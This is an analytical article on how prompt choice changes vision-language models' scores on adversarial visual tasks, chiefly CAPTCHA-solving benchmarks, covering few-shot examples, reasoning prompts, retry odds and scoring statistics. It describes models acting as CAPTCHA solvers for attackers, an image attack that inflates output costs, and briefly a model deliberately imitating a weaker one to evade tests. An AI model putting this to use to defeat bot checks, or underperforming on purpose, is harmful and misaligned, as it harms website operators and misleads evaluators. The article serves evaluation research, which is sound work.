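# How Prompt Choice Affects Vision-Language Models' Scores in Adversarial Security Evaluations

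## What a prompt can change in a visual security test

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text and answers in text. Security evaluators test these models on adversarial perception tasks, which are visual tasks designed to make a machine fail or draw a false conclusion. The most familiar example is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to tell people from automated programs. Other tasks hide a word inside a pattern, attach a false label to an object, or present a generated picture as a photograph. A model's score depends partly on the prompt, the text that goes in with the image. A low score can therefore result from a prompt that suits the model badly or from the model lacking an ability that the task needs.

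Models take one of two roles in these tests. In the attacker's role, the model solves a puzzle that a website set up to keep programs out. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use X for the images on the page, q for the instruction a human visitor would read, and y for the correct answer, which stays on the server. The attacker's program captures X and q, sends them to an off-the-shelf model and submits the model's answer, without ever having access to y. Wang and colleagues simulated this offline on 378 stored puzzles of 18 types, using seven model configurations from 2025.

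In the defender's role, the model must not be fooled by an image that the adversary controls. It might be screening uploads or reading a screenshot for a user. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) describes an attack that alters a picture, optimising the changes to make the model write needlessly long text and so raise its operator's costs. A high score for resisting such images is good for the operator, whereas a high score for solving CAPTCHAs, where the model is the attacker, is bad for websites. An attacker can also rewrite the prompt to suit a type of puzzle they have already seen, but a defender usually has to write it before knowing what image will arrive.

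### One dice puzzle, from pixels to score

One puzzle type in *COGNITION*, which asks for the sum of some dice, comes from a benchmark that Luo, Li and colleagues presented in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). Commercial CAPTCHAs are not open for researchers to collect, so designers drew the benchmark's pictures or generated them with GPT-4o, and human annotators supplied the answers. People solved 93.3% of the benchmark's puzzles, while the best automated agent at the time, built on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%.

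The dice picture has six panels in a grid, each with several dice that carry pips and printed digits. The right answer is the sum of the top faces, which is 69 in the example that follows. The prompt cannot change the picture, so a side face that looks like a top face will look that way under any wording.

The picture first goes to the vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into lists of numbers. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. The system cuts the image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, and each tile into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A projection then converts the patches into a form the language model can read and merges each 2-by-2 block into one, leaving 256 "visual tokens" per tile. Each token covers a square 28 pixels wide, so if the dice are small, one or two tokens may have to represent a whole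 face. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the same three-part design and 2-by-2 merging for a model family that Wang and colleagues tested.

In this standard design the encoder never receives the question, so the dice picture produces the same visual tokens whether the user asks for a sum or for the colour of the table. Some other encoders do use the question. Thirukovalluru and colleagues built one whose patches can draw on it, and it scored 1.3 to 1.5 points higher on average across nine ordinary benchmarks than a model given the same extra training. *iGVLM* (2026) feeds a summary of the instruction into every layer of an existing encoder. The makers of closed models such as GPT-5 do not publish their architectures, so the claim that those models use the standard design is an inference from open models.

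If two dice pictures, one with a sum of 69 and one with 70, left the projection as identical tokens, the language model would have the same input for both, and no wording could make it reliably answer both correctly. Mahran (2026) proves the general result in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, showing that anything an agent computes from what it perceives must be the same for two inputs it cannot tell apart. A model that can tell the two pictures apart may still add badly. Gao, Huang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (2026) that fine spatial detail often disappears at the projection stage, before any reasoning starts.

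The prompt begins to act only inside the language model, where the visual tokens and the words of the prompt form a single sequence. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the position of the question matters. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) moved the question from after the image to before it and changed nothing else. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this shifted the model's internal representation of the image further from its representation of the image alone. The average similarity between the two was 0.91 with the question last and 0.86 with the question first, when it fell to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

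Putting the question before the image lowered accuracy, even though the question could then guide what the model looks for. On NaturalBench, a visual question-answering benchmark, the share of question groups answered correctly was 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the loss to the long run of image tokens between the question and the answer, which leaves the model barely using the question when it produces the answer. Four of the five models they tested showed the same pattern, and Gemma-3-27B showed no clear difference. A prompt can therefore improve or worsen how a model uses its visual tokens, but it cannot restore detail that the encoder dropped.

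Wording can also affect reasoning by supplying a rule. For their direct prompt, Wang and colleagues pass on the human instruction unchanged, "Sum up the numbers on all the dice," which doesn't specify which faces count. In their optimised prompt, rewritten for the task, they tell the model to identify all visible dice, add the pips on the top faces only, and return the total in a set format. A model that had been adding side faces because the first prompt didn't exclude them should improve with the second.

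GPT-5 failed differently on the 69 puzzle. Given the optimised prompt and solved examples, it stated the rule correctly, then reported panel sums of 15, 11, 17, 11, 16 and 22, which do add up to 92. Wang and colleagues looked at four such failures, with totals between 9 and 26 too high, and suspect that the model mistook side faces for top faces, counted some dice twice or misread digits. Since the rule and the addition were correct, the model probably made its mistake in reading the dice. The exact error remains a guess, because a model's written explanation is not a reliable record of what it computed.

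In the last stages, a correct answer can still fail because of its format. The parser, the software that extracts the answer from the model's text, requires a particular format. Wang and colleagues required JSON, a simple machine-readable format, and where a provider offered no way to enforce it, they discarded any response with extra text around the answer. Under that rule, a model that wrote "The total is 69" would score zero even if 69 were correct. The prompt cannot change the parser's rules, but it can get the model to answer in the required format. The scorer then compares the extracted answer with y, and the prompt does not affect that comparison. If y is 69, answers of 70 and 92 both score zero.

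An average score hides such formatting failures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs and look for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. Refusals deserve particular attention in CAPTCHA tests, because a model may recognise the puzzle as a CAPTCHA and decline to solve it.

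### Prompt changes and other changes

Evaluators mostly vary four parts of a prompt. They also vary things outside the prompt, and published comparisons sometimes don't distinguish between the two.

| What the evaluator changes | In the dice puzzle | Prompt change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task wording | "Top faces only" instead of "all the dice" | Yes |
| Request for reasoning | List every die before adding | Yes |
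| Answer format | One integer, in JSON | Yes |
| Solved examples | Two dice puzzles with their sums, before the question | Yes |
| Reasoning budget | GPT-5.1 set to "Medium" or "None" | No |
| Image processing | Crop and enlarge each panel | No |
| Tools | Call a separate dice detector | No |
| Training | Fine-tune the model on dice pictures | No |

The reasoning budget is the easiest setting to confuse with a prompt. An instruction to work step by step is text, which the model may or may not follow. The reasoning budget controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and an evaluator can change it without changing the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore list GPT-5.1 twice, once at each setting, but Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

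Enlarging a panel gives each die more visual tokens, which a prompt cannot do, so a gain from cropping is evidence about resolution rather than wording. Training is even more distinct from prompting, since Mahran treats a prompt as another input to the same model, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so produces a different model. Mahran also allows evaluators to test a whole deployed system, including its prompt template and tools. This is a legitimate test, but the score then applies to the system rather than the bare model.

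Changing only the prompt can still alter several things at once. Wang and colleagues' optimised dice prompt differs from their direct one in wording, reasoning steps and answer format. The average dice score stayed below 20% under both prompts, but even if it had risen, the two scores alone would not have been enough to tell which difference was responsible.

### Measuring the effect, and what a low score leaves open

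The usual score is Pass@1, the share of puzzles for which a model's first answer matches the correct one.

The prompt effect is the difference between two such scores when only the prompt changes:

prompt effect = score with prompt B − score with prompt A

Only the prompt changes, while the model, settings, images, parser and scorer stay the same. Because both prompts are tested on the same puzzles, any difference in score comes from puzzles whose outcome flips. If b of the N puzzles go from wrong to right and c go from right to wrong, the effect is (b − c)/N. The effect can be zero even when many puzzles flip, provided equal numbers flip in each direction.

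Pairing the items also allows a fair test of whether a difference is more than luck. Abhinandan and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores items with the same result under both prompts and checks whether the rest changed in one direction more often than chance would predict. The dice set has 11 puzzles, so each is worth about 9 percentage points. A new prompt that broke none would have to fix six puzzles to meet the conventional 5% threshold, because fixing five would raise the score by 45 points but give a p-value of only 0.06.

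Papers report gains either in percentage points or relative to the starting score, and the two figures can look very different. The rise from 27.0% to 35.1% on NaturalBench is a gain of 8.1 percentage points, or 30% of the starting score.

A capability limit is a failure that remains under every reasonable prompt because the model lacks the needed ability. Evaluators can't observe one directly because they can't try every reasonable prompt, but they can try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. (The US draft guidance behind the International Network's document, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026, uses the term "performance optimisation".) A model's capability on a task can be treated as the highest score it would reach under any reasonable prompt, so its score under one particular prompt cannot exceed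 its capability. A score of 60% therefore shows that the model can do at least that well, while a score of 5% is compatible with almost any capability above it. The International Network similarly notes that a model's poor performance under an unsuitable prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a suitable one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a related warning that the measured rate of harmful output depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Sampling alone can seriously distort scores on sets as small as the dice puzzles. A model that would solve 24% of such puzzles in the long run would score zero on 11 of them about one time in twenty.

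A score is usually a lower bound on a model's ability, but there are exceptions, mostly among high scores. A model can guess well or find a shortcut that avoids the task. If an evaluator tries thirty prompts and reports the best score, that score will reflect some luck as well as any real improvement. The International Network's remedy is to tune prompts on one part of the data and report the score on the rest, typically 20 to 30%. For the dice puzzles, that would leave two or three items, far too few to report a score on, so tuning a dice prompt seriously would require more puzzles.

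An evaluator who infers a capability limit from failures alone assumes that the model is trying, and testing more prompts does not remove the need for that assumption. Mahran proves that a sufficiently discerning model could imitate a weaker one so exactly that no test of its behaviour would reveal the difference.

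## Eighteen CAPTCHA types under direct, optimised and few-shot prompts

*COGNITION*, which Wang and colleagues posted on 2 December 2025 and revised in 2026, compares prompts on 18 types of CAPTCHA, including the dice puzzle. The puzzles came from a collection by Luo and colleagues. It had 225 puzzles of 20 types when published, but had probably grown by the time Wang and colleagues used it, because they started with more than 400. After dropping two types that their software couldn't handle, correcting labels and putting the answers into a common format, they had 378 puzzles.

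The CAPTCHA types differ in what the solver has to return. In Select_Animal, it picks the cells of a small grid that contain a given animal, such as a fox. In Bingo, it swaps two cells to complete a line of matching symbols. In Place_Dot, it marks a point on the image at the end of a car's path. It returns an angle in Rotation_Match and a whole number in Dice_Count. The types also vary in size, with 48 puzzles in Rotation_Match but only ten each in Click_Order, Patch_Select, Path_Finder and Misleading_Click.

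The seven configurations were GPT-5, GPT-5.1 at two reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. Wang and colleagues ran all seven with direct prompts and again with optimised prompts. They then gave GPT-5 alone a few-shot prompt on the six hardest types.

Wang and colleagues describe the optimised prompts as task-specific templates that clarify the reasoning steps and specify the answer format. They describe no program that proposes and scores candidate prompts, so a person most likely wrote each template. The comparison therefore measures the gain from one sensible rewrite, and a search over many wordings might find a better one.

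Rewriting a prompt can also introduce problems. The optimised dice prompt contains the instruction "sum the pips", and a model following it literally would leave out the digits printed on the dice. GPT-5's totals were too high, so this is unlikely to explain its errors, but it could have led other models to get some answers wrong. The request for JSON in the optimised prompts may matter less than it appears, because Wang and colleagues constrained the answer format for every puzzle type, apparently under the direct prompts too. If so, the direct runs already had part of the benefit.

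### A small average gain

Across the seven configurations, the optimised prompts raised average Pass@1 by 1.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give both averages in their text for three models, all of which gained more than that.

| Model | Direct prompt | Optimised prompt | Change in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 60.7% | +1.3 | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.1% | 60.4% | +2.3 | 4% |
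| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 57.1% | +6.9 | 14% |
| Average of all seven | 42.3% | 43.4% | +1.1 | 3% |

At least one other configuration must have done worse with the optimised prompts. An average gain of 1.1 points over seven configurations is 7.7 points in total, but the three models in the table gained 10.5. The other four (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL and the other GPT-5.1 setting) must therefore have had a net loss of about 2.8 points, or 1.8 with the most favourable rounding.

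The prompt also changed how the models compared. GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.2 points with direct prompts but by only 3.6 with optimised ones. An evaluator who ran only the direct prompts would have attributed the whole 9.2-point gap to a difference in ability.

The averages don't seem to weight every puzzle equally. GPT-5's score of 59.4% doesn't match any whole number of the 378 puzzles, since solving 224 would give 59.3% and solving 225 would give 59.5%. Wang and colleagues probably averaged the scores of the 18 types, which would make the ten Click_Order puzzles count as much as the 48 Rotation_Match puzzles. If so, GPT-5's gain of 1.3 points is about what it would get from solving two or three more puzzles in a single ten-puzzle type.

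### The 40% line and what retries do to it

Wang and colleagues sorted the types by average score across the seven configurations, with 40% as a working threshold. They call eleven types "broken" because the average was above 40% under both prompts, including Select_Animal, Bingo, Path_Finder and Image_Recognition, which asks for all the images in a grid that show a given object. The six "hard" types stayed below 20% under both prompts: Dice_Count, Place_Dot, Pick_Area, Click_Order, Rotation_Match and Patch_Select. The remaining type is Geometry_Click, where the solver clicks a named letter or shape. Its score improved to around 30%, and they class it as borderline and treat it as effectively broken.

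No type's average crossed the 40% line when the prompt changed. This is Wang and colleagues' main reason for thinking that the gap between easy and hard types comes from the tasks rather than from poor prompting. They also write that many recognition puzzles quickly become solvable with modest prompt engineering. That is harder to reconcile with their own tiers, since all eleven broken types were above 40% before the prompt was improved.

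Two counting tasks fell in opposite tiers. Models averaged above 40% on Dart_Count, where the solver chooses the dartboard whose darts add up to a given number, but below 20% on Dice_Count, where the solver must give a total with no options to choose from. Since both tasks require counting, the difference may come from the clutter in the dice pictures or from the chance of guessing the right dartboard.

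How much protection a low score gives a website depends on how many attempts the site allows. If a model solves a share p of puzzles on the first attempt, and each new attempt is independent of the last, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

Success@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Path_Finder is an easy type, with an average above 60% even under direct prompts. At a 60% success rate, a model has a 93.6% chance (1 − 0.4³) of passing within three attempts. On Click_Order, a hard type, GPT-5 scored 10% with the optimised prompt, which gives a 27.1% chance (1 − 0.9³). A model exactly on the 40% line would have a 78.4% chance. Wang and colleagues calculated their three-attempt figures for the 18 types the same way, from first-attempt scores, without running the retries.

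Parts of the hard tier look less safe under this formula. GPT-5 scored 30% on Patch_Select with the optimised prompt, so it would pass within three attempts 65.7% of the time. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats even a 50% pass rate as a critical failure and argues that a robust defence must keep machine success close to zero. Patch_Select fails that standard against GPT-5, even though its average across models puts it in the hard tier.

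Retries also change how much a better prompt helps. A prompt that raises single-attempt success from 10% to 20% raises three-attempt success from 27.1% to 48.8%, while one that raises it from 80% to 90% raises three-attempt success only from 99.2% to 99.9%. A small prompt effect on a hard CAPTCHA type can therefore matter more to a website than a large effect on a type that models already solve.

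Treating attempts as independent is reasonable only if the site shows a new puzzle after each failure, as Wang and colleagues assume. Suppose a model always solves half the puzzles of a type and never solves the rest. Its chance of success within three attempts is 87.5% if each puzzle is new and randomly chosen, but stays at 50% if the site repeats the same puzzle, however many times the model tries.

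For an attacker who pays for every call, the relevant figure is the average number of calls per success, which is 1/p, where p is the success rate per call. For GPT-5 on Click_Order, that is ten. Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the expected number of attempts when the site imposes a cap, which yields 2.71 for Click_Order with three attempts. This lower figure is the average number of attempts per session, and nearly three-quarters of those sessions would fail. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 costs under ten US cents per success on the broken types, compared with 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle at services that pay people to solve them.

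### Two solved examples

For the few-shot test, Wang and colleagues placed two solved puzzles of the same type before the optimised prompt. Scores then rose a lot on some CAPTCHA types and fell a lot on others, whereas average scores across types had changed very little between the direct and optimised prompts.

| Type | What the solver does | Puzzles in benchmark | GPT-5, optimised prompt | GPT-5, two examples added |
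| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation_Match | Turns an object to match a reference direction | 48 | 0% | 50% |
| Click_Order | Clicks icons in a given order | 10 | 10% | 25% |
| Dice_Count | Adds up the dice | 11 | At or near 0% | 0% |
| Place_Dot | Marks the end of a car's path | 32 | 15% | 0% |
| Pick_Area | Clicks the largest outlined region | 30 | 20% | 0% |
| Patch_Select | Selects the grid squares that contain an object | 10 | 30% | 0% |

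Wang and colleagues write that the last four types "remain unsolved", but GPT-5 solved some Place_Dot, Pick_Area and Patch_Select puzzles without examples. If the dice score counts as zero under both prompts, the average over the six types is 12.5% both with and without examples. An evaluator who looked only at that average would conclude that examples make no difference. An attacker who chose the better prompt for each type would average 23.3%, although part of that gain would be luck, because the attacker would be choosing prompts by the same scores that make up the average.

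Rotation_Match is the clearest case of a low score that came from the prompt. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5 went from solving none of the puzzles to solving half of them, using the same weights and the same kind of picture. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the examples reducing the task to simple pattern matching. Another possibility is that GPT-5 had been measuring the angle in the wrong direction or from the wrong starting position, and the examples showed it the convention. Such a mistake would make a model fail consistently even when it sees the object's orientation correctly. Because of the higher score, Wang and colleagues moved the type out of their hard group and now call it near-broken.

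Patch_Select shows the opposite effect. The solver sees a photograph under a 5-by-5 grid and must select every square that contains the target. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5 selected no squares. Wang and colleagues read its explanations for four puzzles, whose targets were a bridge, an hourglass, a bench and a maple leaf. In all four, GPT-5 described the picture from the solved example, a night-time street festival with a large moon-like installation, stalls and chalk drawings on the pavement. It then reported, with a stated confidence of about 0.88, that the scene contained no bridge or no bench, depending on the question.

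GPT-5's zero with examples doesn't show whether it could have found the bridge, because it answered about the wrong picture. Its 30% without examples is better evidence of its ability, and guessing can't account for that score, because a 5-by-5 grid allows more than 33 million different selections and only one counts as correct. Adding examples therefore lowered the score by 30 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model confusing the example with the question. If a fault in the test software sent the example picture in place of the test picture, the model would give the same explanations, so the logged requests would be worth checking.

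They add that this confusion was much rarer on other types such as Dice_Count and Place_Dot. It would also be harder to spot there. A list of dice totals looks much the same whichever dice picture the model read, whereas a description of a street festival is immediately recognisable as a mistake.

The sizes of these changes depend on how many puzzles GPT-5 attempted, and the published scores don't match the published puzzle counts. Click_Order has ten puzzles, so a score could be 20% or 30%, but not the published 25%. Place_Dot has 32, so four or five correct answers would give 12.5% or 15.6%, not the published 15%. If Wang and colleagues took the two Click_Order examples from the set of ten, eight puzzles would remain, and two correct answers would give 25%. They may instead have run only four puzzles per type, since all six few-shot scores are multiples of 25% and their analyses of the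 dice and Patch_Select failures each cover four puzzles.

With only four puzzles per type, several of the changes could be chance. A model that solves 20% of Pick_Area puzzles in the long run would fail all four 41% of the time, and one that solves 15% of Place_Dot puzzles would do so 52% of the time. The Click_Order gain would be a single correct answer, and a model with an unchanged 10% success rate would get at least one right in four tries about a third of the time. Chance would be a less likely explanation for the Rotation_Match gain, because a model with a 5% chance on each puzzle would solve two or more out of four only 1.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues have released their recorded outputs, which should show the actual number of puzzles behind each score.

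The examples also slowed GPT-5 down. It took an average of 43.4 seconds across the six types, two to three times as long as with the optimised prompt alone, and more than 90 seconds on the dice. On Click_Order, raising the success rate from 10% to 25% would cut the expected number of attempts from ten to four. If the slowdown on that type was close to the average, an attacker would save little or no time.

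### An attacker that remembers its failures

The retry formula assumes that each attempt is independent, but a real attacker could show the model the results of its earlier attempts. Wang and colleagues tested this on hard CAPTCHA types by keeping the model's previous reasoning in the session, along with whether each answer passed or failed. This also changes the prompt, because the history is added before the next puzzle. It resembles a few-shot prompt whose examples are the model's own answers, marked right or wrong, without the correct solution.

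The attacker with memory reached a success rate of 24.4%, compared with the 21.0% that independent attempts would have given. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test, not as an estimate of success on real websites. The small gain of 3.4 points is unsurprising because the model gets so little feedback. After a failed dice puzzle, it learns that its total was wrong but not whether it was too high or which die it misread, and the next puzzle shows different dice. This memory could help a model drop a mistaken rule, such as counting side faces, but would help much less if the model has the right rule and misreads the picture.

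### Outside puzzles and a redesigned one

In the 2026 revision, Wang and colleagues added 80 puzzles of three types from outside the original collection. In Symbol_Count the solver counts specified symbols in a partly covered grid, in Hole_Counting it selects the shapes with a given number of holes, and in Relation_Match it picks the object that fits a described relation in a 3D scene. Scores on all three types stayed below 17%. Wang and colleagues used the optimised-prompt setup for these puzzles, so the results don't show how much a different prompt would change the scores.

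Symbol_Count and Hole_Counting were also likely to be hard for models from the start. They come from Liu and colleagues, who set out to design puzzles that people can solve and automated agents can't. The team chose 27 puzzle families to target known weaknesses of models, tested candidates on a model and on people, and kept the families that agents still found difficult. Models of the same generation are therefore almost certain to score low on these puzzles. Such scores confirm that the selection worked, but they add little independent support for the idea that counting in general is too hard for these models.

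Wang and colleagues also redesigned an easy type, Select_Animal, to make it harder. Leading models solved over 95% of the original puzzles. In the new version, the solver has to click the animal's visible eyes, so it must work out how many are showing and place each click within a small tolerance. The GPT and Gemini models they tested scored 0%, Qwen3-VL scored 20.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 23.3%. In their abstract, they describe a fall from over 95% to 0%, which is true of the GPT and Gemini models but not of the other two.

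Some failures look like errors of perception or expectation. Models clicked on an animal's cheek where a second eye would have been if the face had been turned towards the viewer. Other clicks landed on the face but missed the eye. The way two model families report coordinates might also help explain why every model in them scored exactly zero, while two other models scored more than 20%.

The redesign changes the question, the answer format and the scoring rule together, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of them. Wang and colleagues argue that pointing at eyes comes naturally to people, but they ran no experiments with human participants. A CAPTCHA has to let people through as well as keep programs out, and an eye that is hard for a model to hit within the tolerance may also be hard for someone using a small phone screen.

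### Limits of the models or of the prompts

Wang and colleagues conclude that the resistance of the hard types is "neither accidental nor an artifact of poor prompting" and reflects structural limitations of current models. Their Rotation_Match result is the strongest reason for caution about that conclusion. Under the direct and optimised prompts, Rotation_Match looked like the other hard types, with an average below 20% across seven configurations, and GPT-5 solved none of the puzzles with the optimised prompt. Adding two examples was enough to change that, so low scores under the first two prompts are not sufficient evidence of a structural limit.

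They emphasise that the same types were hard for every model, which does make it less likely that one model's quirks explain the result. But the models also shared the same prompts, so a flaw in a template, such as an unstated convention for angles, would lower all their scores. Six of the seven configurations never received examples, so for them the conclusion depends on two prompts per type.

The evidence is not equally strong for all five remaining hard types. It is strongest for Dice_Count, where GPT-5 failed with the direct wording, with an explicit rule and with examples. In the 69 puzzle, it failed even though it had the rule and the addition right. The four totals that Wang and colleagues examined were all too high. Random misreadings should sometimes make a total too low, so these errors suggest a systematic cause, such as mistaking side faces for top faces. None of the three prompts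 described how to tell the two apart, so a prompt that did might still help.

In Pick_Area, GPT-5 sometimes named the wrong region before it clicked. In one puzzle it wrote that the broadest region was in the top-right corner and clicked there, but the largest region was elsewhere, which suggests that it misjudged area. It still solved 20% of these puzzles without examples. Click_Order provides weaker evidence of a visual problem, because GPT-5 usually named the icons in the right order and then clicked in the wrong places, which could be a problem with coordinates. For Patch_Select, the few-shot score of zero isn't usable, which leaves only a score of 30% under a single rewritten prompt.

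Any limit found this way also applies only to the models tested. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both newer than any model Wang and colleagues compared, reached 100% on Select_Animal, and that models now solve 80 to 90% of Bingo puzzles. Both types were already in the broken tier, so these results don't show whether dice CAPTCHAs have become easier. Wang and colleagues expect model progress to change their results, and note that they made no direct comparison with solvers that add their own processing steps.

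## Asking for reasoning before the answer

Wang and colleagues' optimised prompts changed the rules, the reasoning steps and the answer format together. An evaluator can test the effect of requesting reasoning separately by comparing a prompt that asks only for the answer with one that asks for written reasoning first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues introduced this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, in 2022 to help language models solve arithmetic word problems. Their prompts included worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues then found a version that needs none.

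*Reasoning Under Vision* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the comparison to CAPTCHAs. Its benchmark, CAPTCHA-X, has 1,839 puzzles in seven categories from real services such as Google's reCAPTCHA and hCaptcha. Each model either gave click coordinates alone or wrote out its reasoning first. The study covered seven models in its first version, in October 2025, and ten in the November revision.

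Annotators marked by hand the regions where a click counts. A puzzle is solved only if every action is of the right kind, comes in the right order and lands in its region, so small improvements in accuracy per action multiply. If a model gets each click right 50% of the time, independently, it solves 6% of four-click puzzles. Raising its accuracy per click to 67% raises the share it solves to 20%.

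### What a gain of 38.75% amounts to

In the revised version, Song and colleagues report that reasoning improves accuracy by 38.75% on average. This is a relative gain, not a rise of 38.75 percentage points. Their results table has 70 scores for each prompt (ten models on seven types), and the averages here are computed from that table:

- Without reasoning: 1,101.38 ÷ 70 = 15.7%
- With reasoning: 1,407.98 ÷ 70 = 20.1%
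- Gain: 4.4 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score

The table therefore gives a relative gain of 28%, not 38.75%. The October version reported 27.5%, which matches its averages (21.4% without reasoning and 27.3% with it). The 38.75% figure may come from calculating relative gains separately and then averaging them. In the October table, this method gives 33% when the gains are calculated for each type and 43% when they are calculated for each model.

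A ZDNet Korea heading leaves out the word "relative" and sets 15.7% without reasoning beside a "38.75%" leap with it, so a reader could easily conclude that accuracy more than doubled. Even taken at face value, a relative gain of 38.75% would lift 15.7% only to 21.8%.

Song and colleagues also report a McNemar test with p < 0.001, but they don't give the counts. If the test pooled all ten models, a result like that was close to inevitable. Ten models on 1,839 puzzles make 18,390 pairs, and a net gain of 4.4 points means about 800 more pairs changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The test statistic is the square of that difference divided by the number of changed pairs. Even if every pair had changed, it would be about 35, well above the 10.8 needed for p < 0.001. Pooling would also treat the ten results for each puzzle as independent.

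The scores with and without reasoning may not cover exactly the same puzzles. In the October table, all seven reCAPTCHA scores with reasoning match a whole number of puzzles solved out of 300 (10.67%, for example, is 32). Three of the seven scores without reasoning (1.82%, 1.52% and 56.52%) don't. Some runs may have used fewer puzzles, or the team may have left out responses that their software couldn't read.

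### Half the gain comes from hCaptcha

The averages by type, computed from the October table's seven models, show how uneven the effect is.

| Type | Coordinates only | Reasoning first | Change in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gobang | 8.0% | 11.3% | +3.3 | 41% |
| reCAPTCHA | 13.8% | 22.4% | +8.5 | 62% |
| IconCrush | 18.7% | 23.0% | +4.3 | 23% |
| Icon | 19.5% | 20.7% | +1.2 | 6% |
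| hCaptcha | 22.9% | 42.7% | +19.8 | 86% |
| VTT | 32.6% | 33.5% | +0.9 | 3% |
| Space Reasoning | 34.3% | 37.4% | +3.1 | 9% |

hCaptcha accounts for 48% of the total gain, and most of that comes from four models. OpenAI's o3 rose from 0% to 27.7%, GPT-4o from 1.9% to 23.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.8% to 43.2% and Claude Opus 4 from 0% to 26.7%. Without hCaptcha, the average gain over the other six types would be 3.6 points instead of 5.9.

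Song and colleagues write that asking for reasoning "almost always improves solving accuracy". Accuracy rose in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and type, stayed the same in six (five of them at zero), and fell in eight. The largest drops were for o3 on Icon, from 29.8% to 22.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on VTT, from 26.7% to 19.3%.

### Near-zero starting scores

A jump from zero to 27% could mean that the model has to work through the puzzle in words to solve it. It could also mean that the coordinates-only prompt made the model answer in the wrong format, for example by giving one click where the puzzle needs three, or coordinates on a different scale from the one the scorer expects.

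Problems with the models' output may explain some of the low hCaptcha scores without reasoning. The small GPT-5-nano scored 40.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 36.1%, while Claude Opus 4 scored zero. Claude scored 8% on Gobang and 13% on Icon, where the other two scored zero, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation for its hCaptcha score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hCaptcha score without reasoning is 81.35% in the main results but 0% in the table where Song and colleagues compare whole solvers. One of these figures may be an error, but if both are correct, an output problem is more likely than a missing ability.

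*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of this kind. GThinker, an open model trained to reason in writing, averaged 62.5% across 13 spatial benchmarks with its usual reasoning prompt and 39.4% when asked to answer directly. The direct prompt often made it produce malformed text, in one example an endless run of blank lines, so the gap in scores alone doesn't show that GThinker needs reasoning to see where things are.

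Song and colleagues also measured how far the clicks landed from the targets. On hCaptcha, reasoning cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's average error from 153 to 58 pixels and Claude's from 134 to 64. These measurements show that at least some answers contained readable coordinates, though a wrong coordinate scale could still explain the large errors. *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) reports a related gap in general-purpose models, whose internal attention can peak on the right target while the coordinates they write miss it.

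An evaluator could resolve much of this by sorting the raw responses that failed when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning into unreadable answers, missing clicks, clicks that become correct after rescaling, and clicks on the wrong object. The evaluator could also test a third prompt that asks only for coordinates but states the scale and the number of clicks. If o3 reached 27% with that prompt, the original zero was an output problem. If it still scored zero and the failed clicks were on the wrong objects, the evidence that reasoning helps would be much stronger.

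Asking for reasoning can also break the format of a model's answers. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning from text alone and found that asking for reasoning reduced the share of valid JSON answers at the hardest level in 11 of 13 models. Mistral-7B's share fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy scores might mistake these formatting failures for worse spatial reasoning.

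### Hard tasks, easy tasks and the choice of scale

Song and colleagues report that reasoning helps most on hard CAPTCHA types. ZDNet Korea reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between difficulty and gain in the revised version. By contrast, Wang and colleagues concluded that better prompts mainly help on types that models can already solve. Part of this conflict arises because the two teams measured gains differently.

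Points and relative gain are two possible scales. A third is log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Statisticians often use this scale for success rates because it has no floor or ceiling. Suppose a better prompt adds 0.5 to the log-odds at every level of difficulty:

| Starting score | New score | Change in points | Relative gain |
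| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8% | +3 | 60% |
| 50% | 62% | +12 | 24% |
| 95% | 97% | +2 | 2% |

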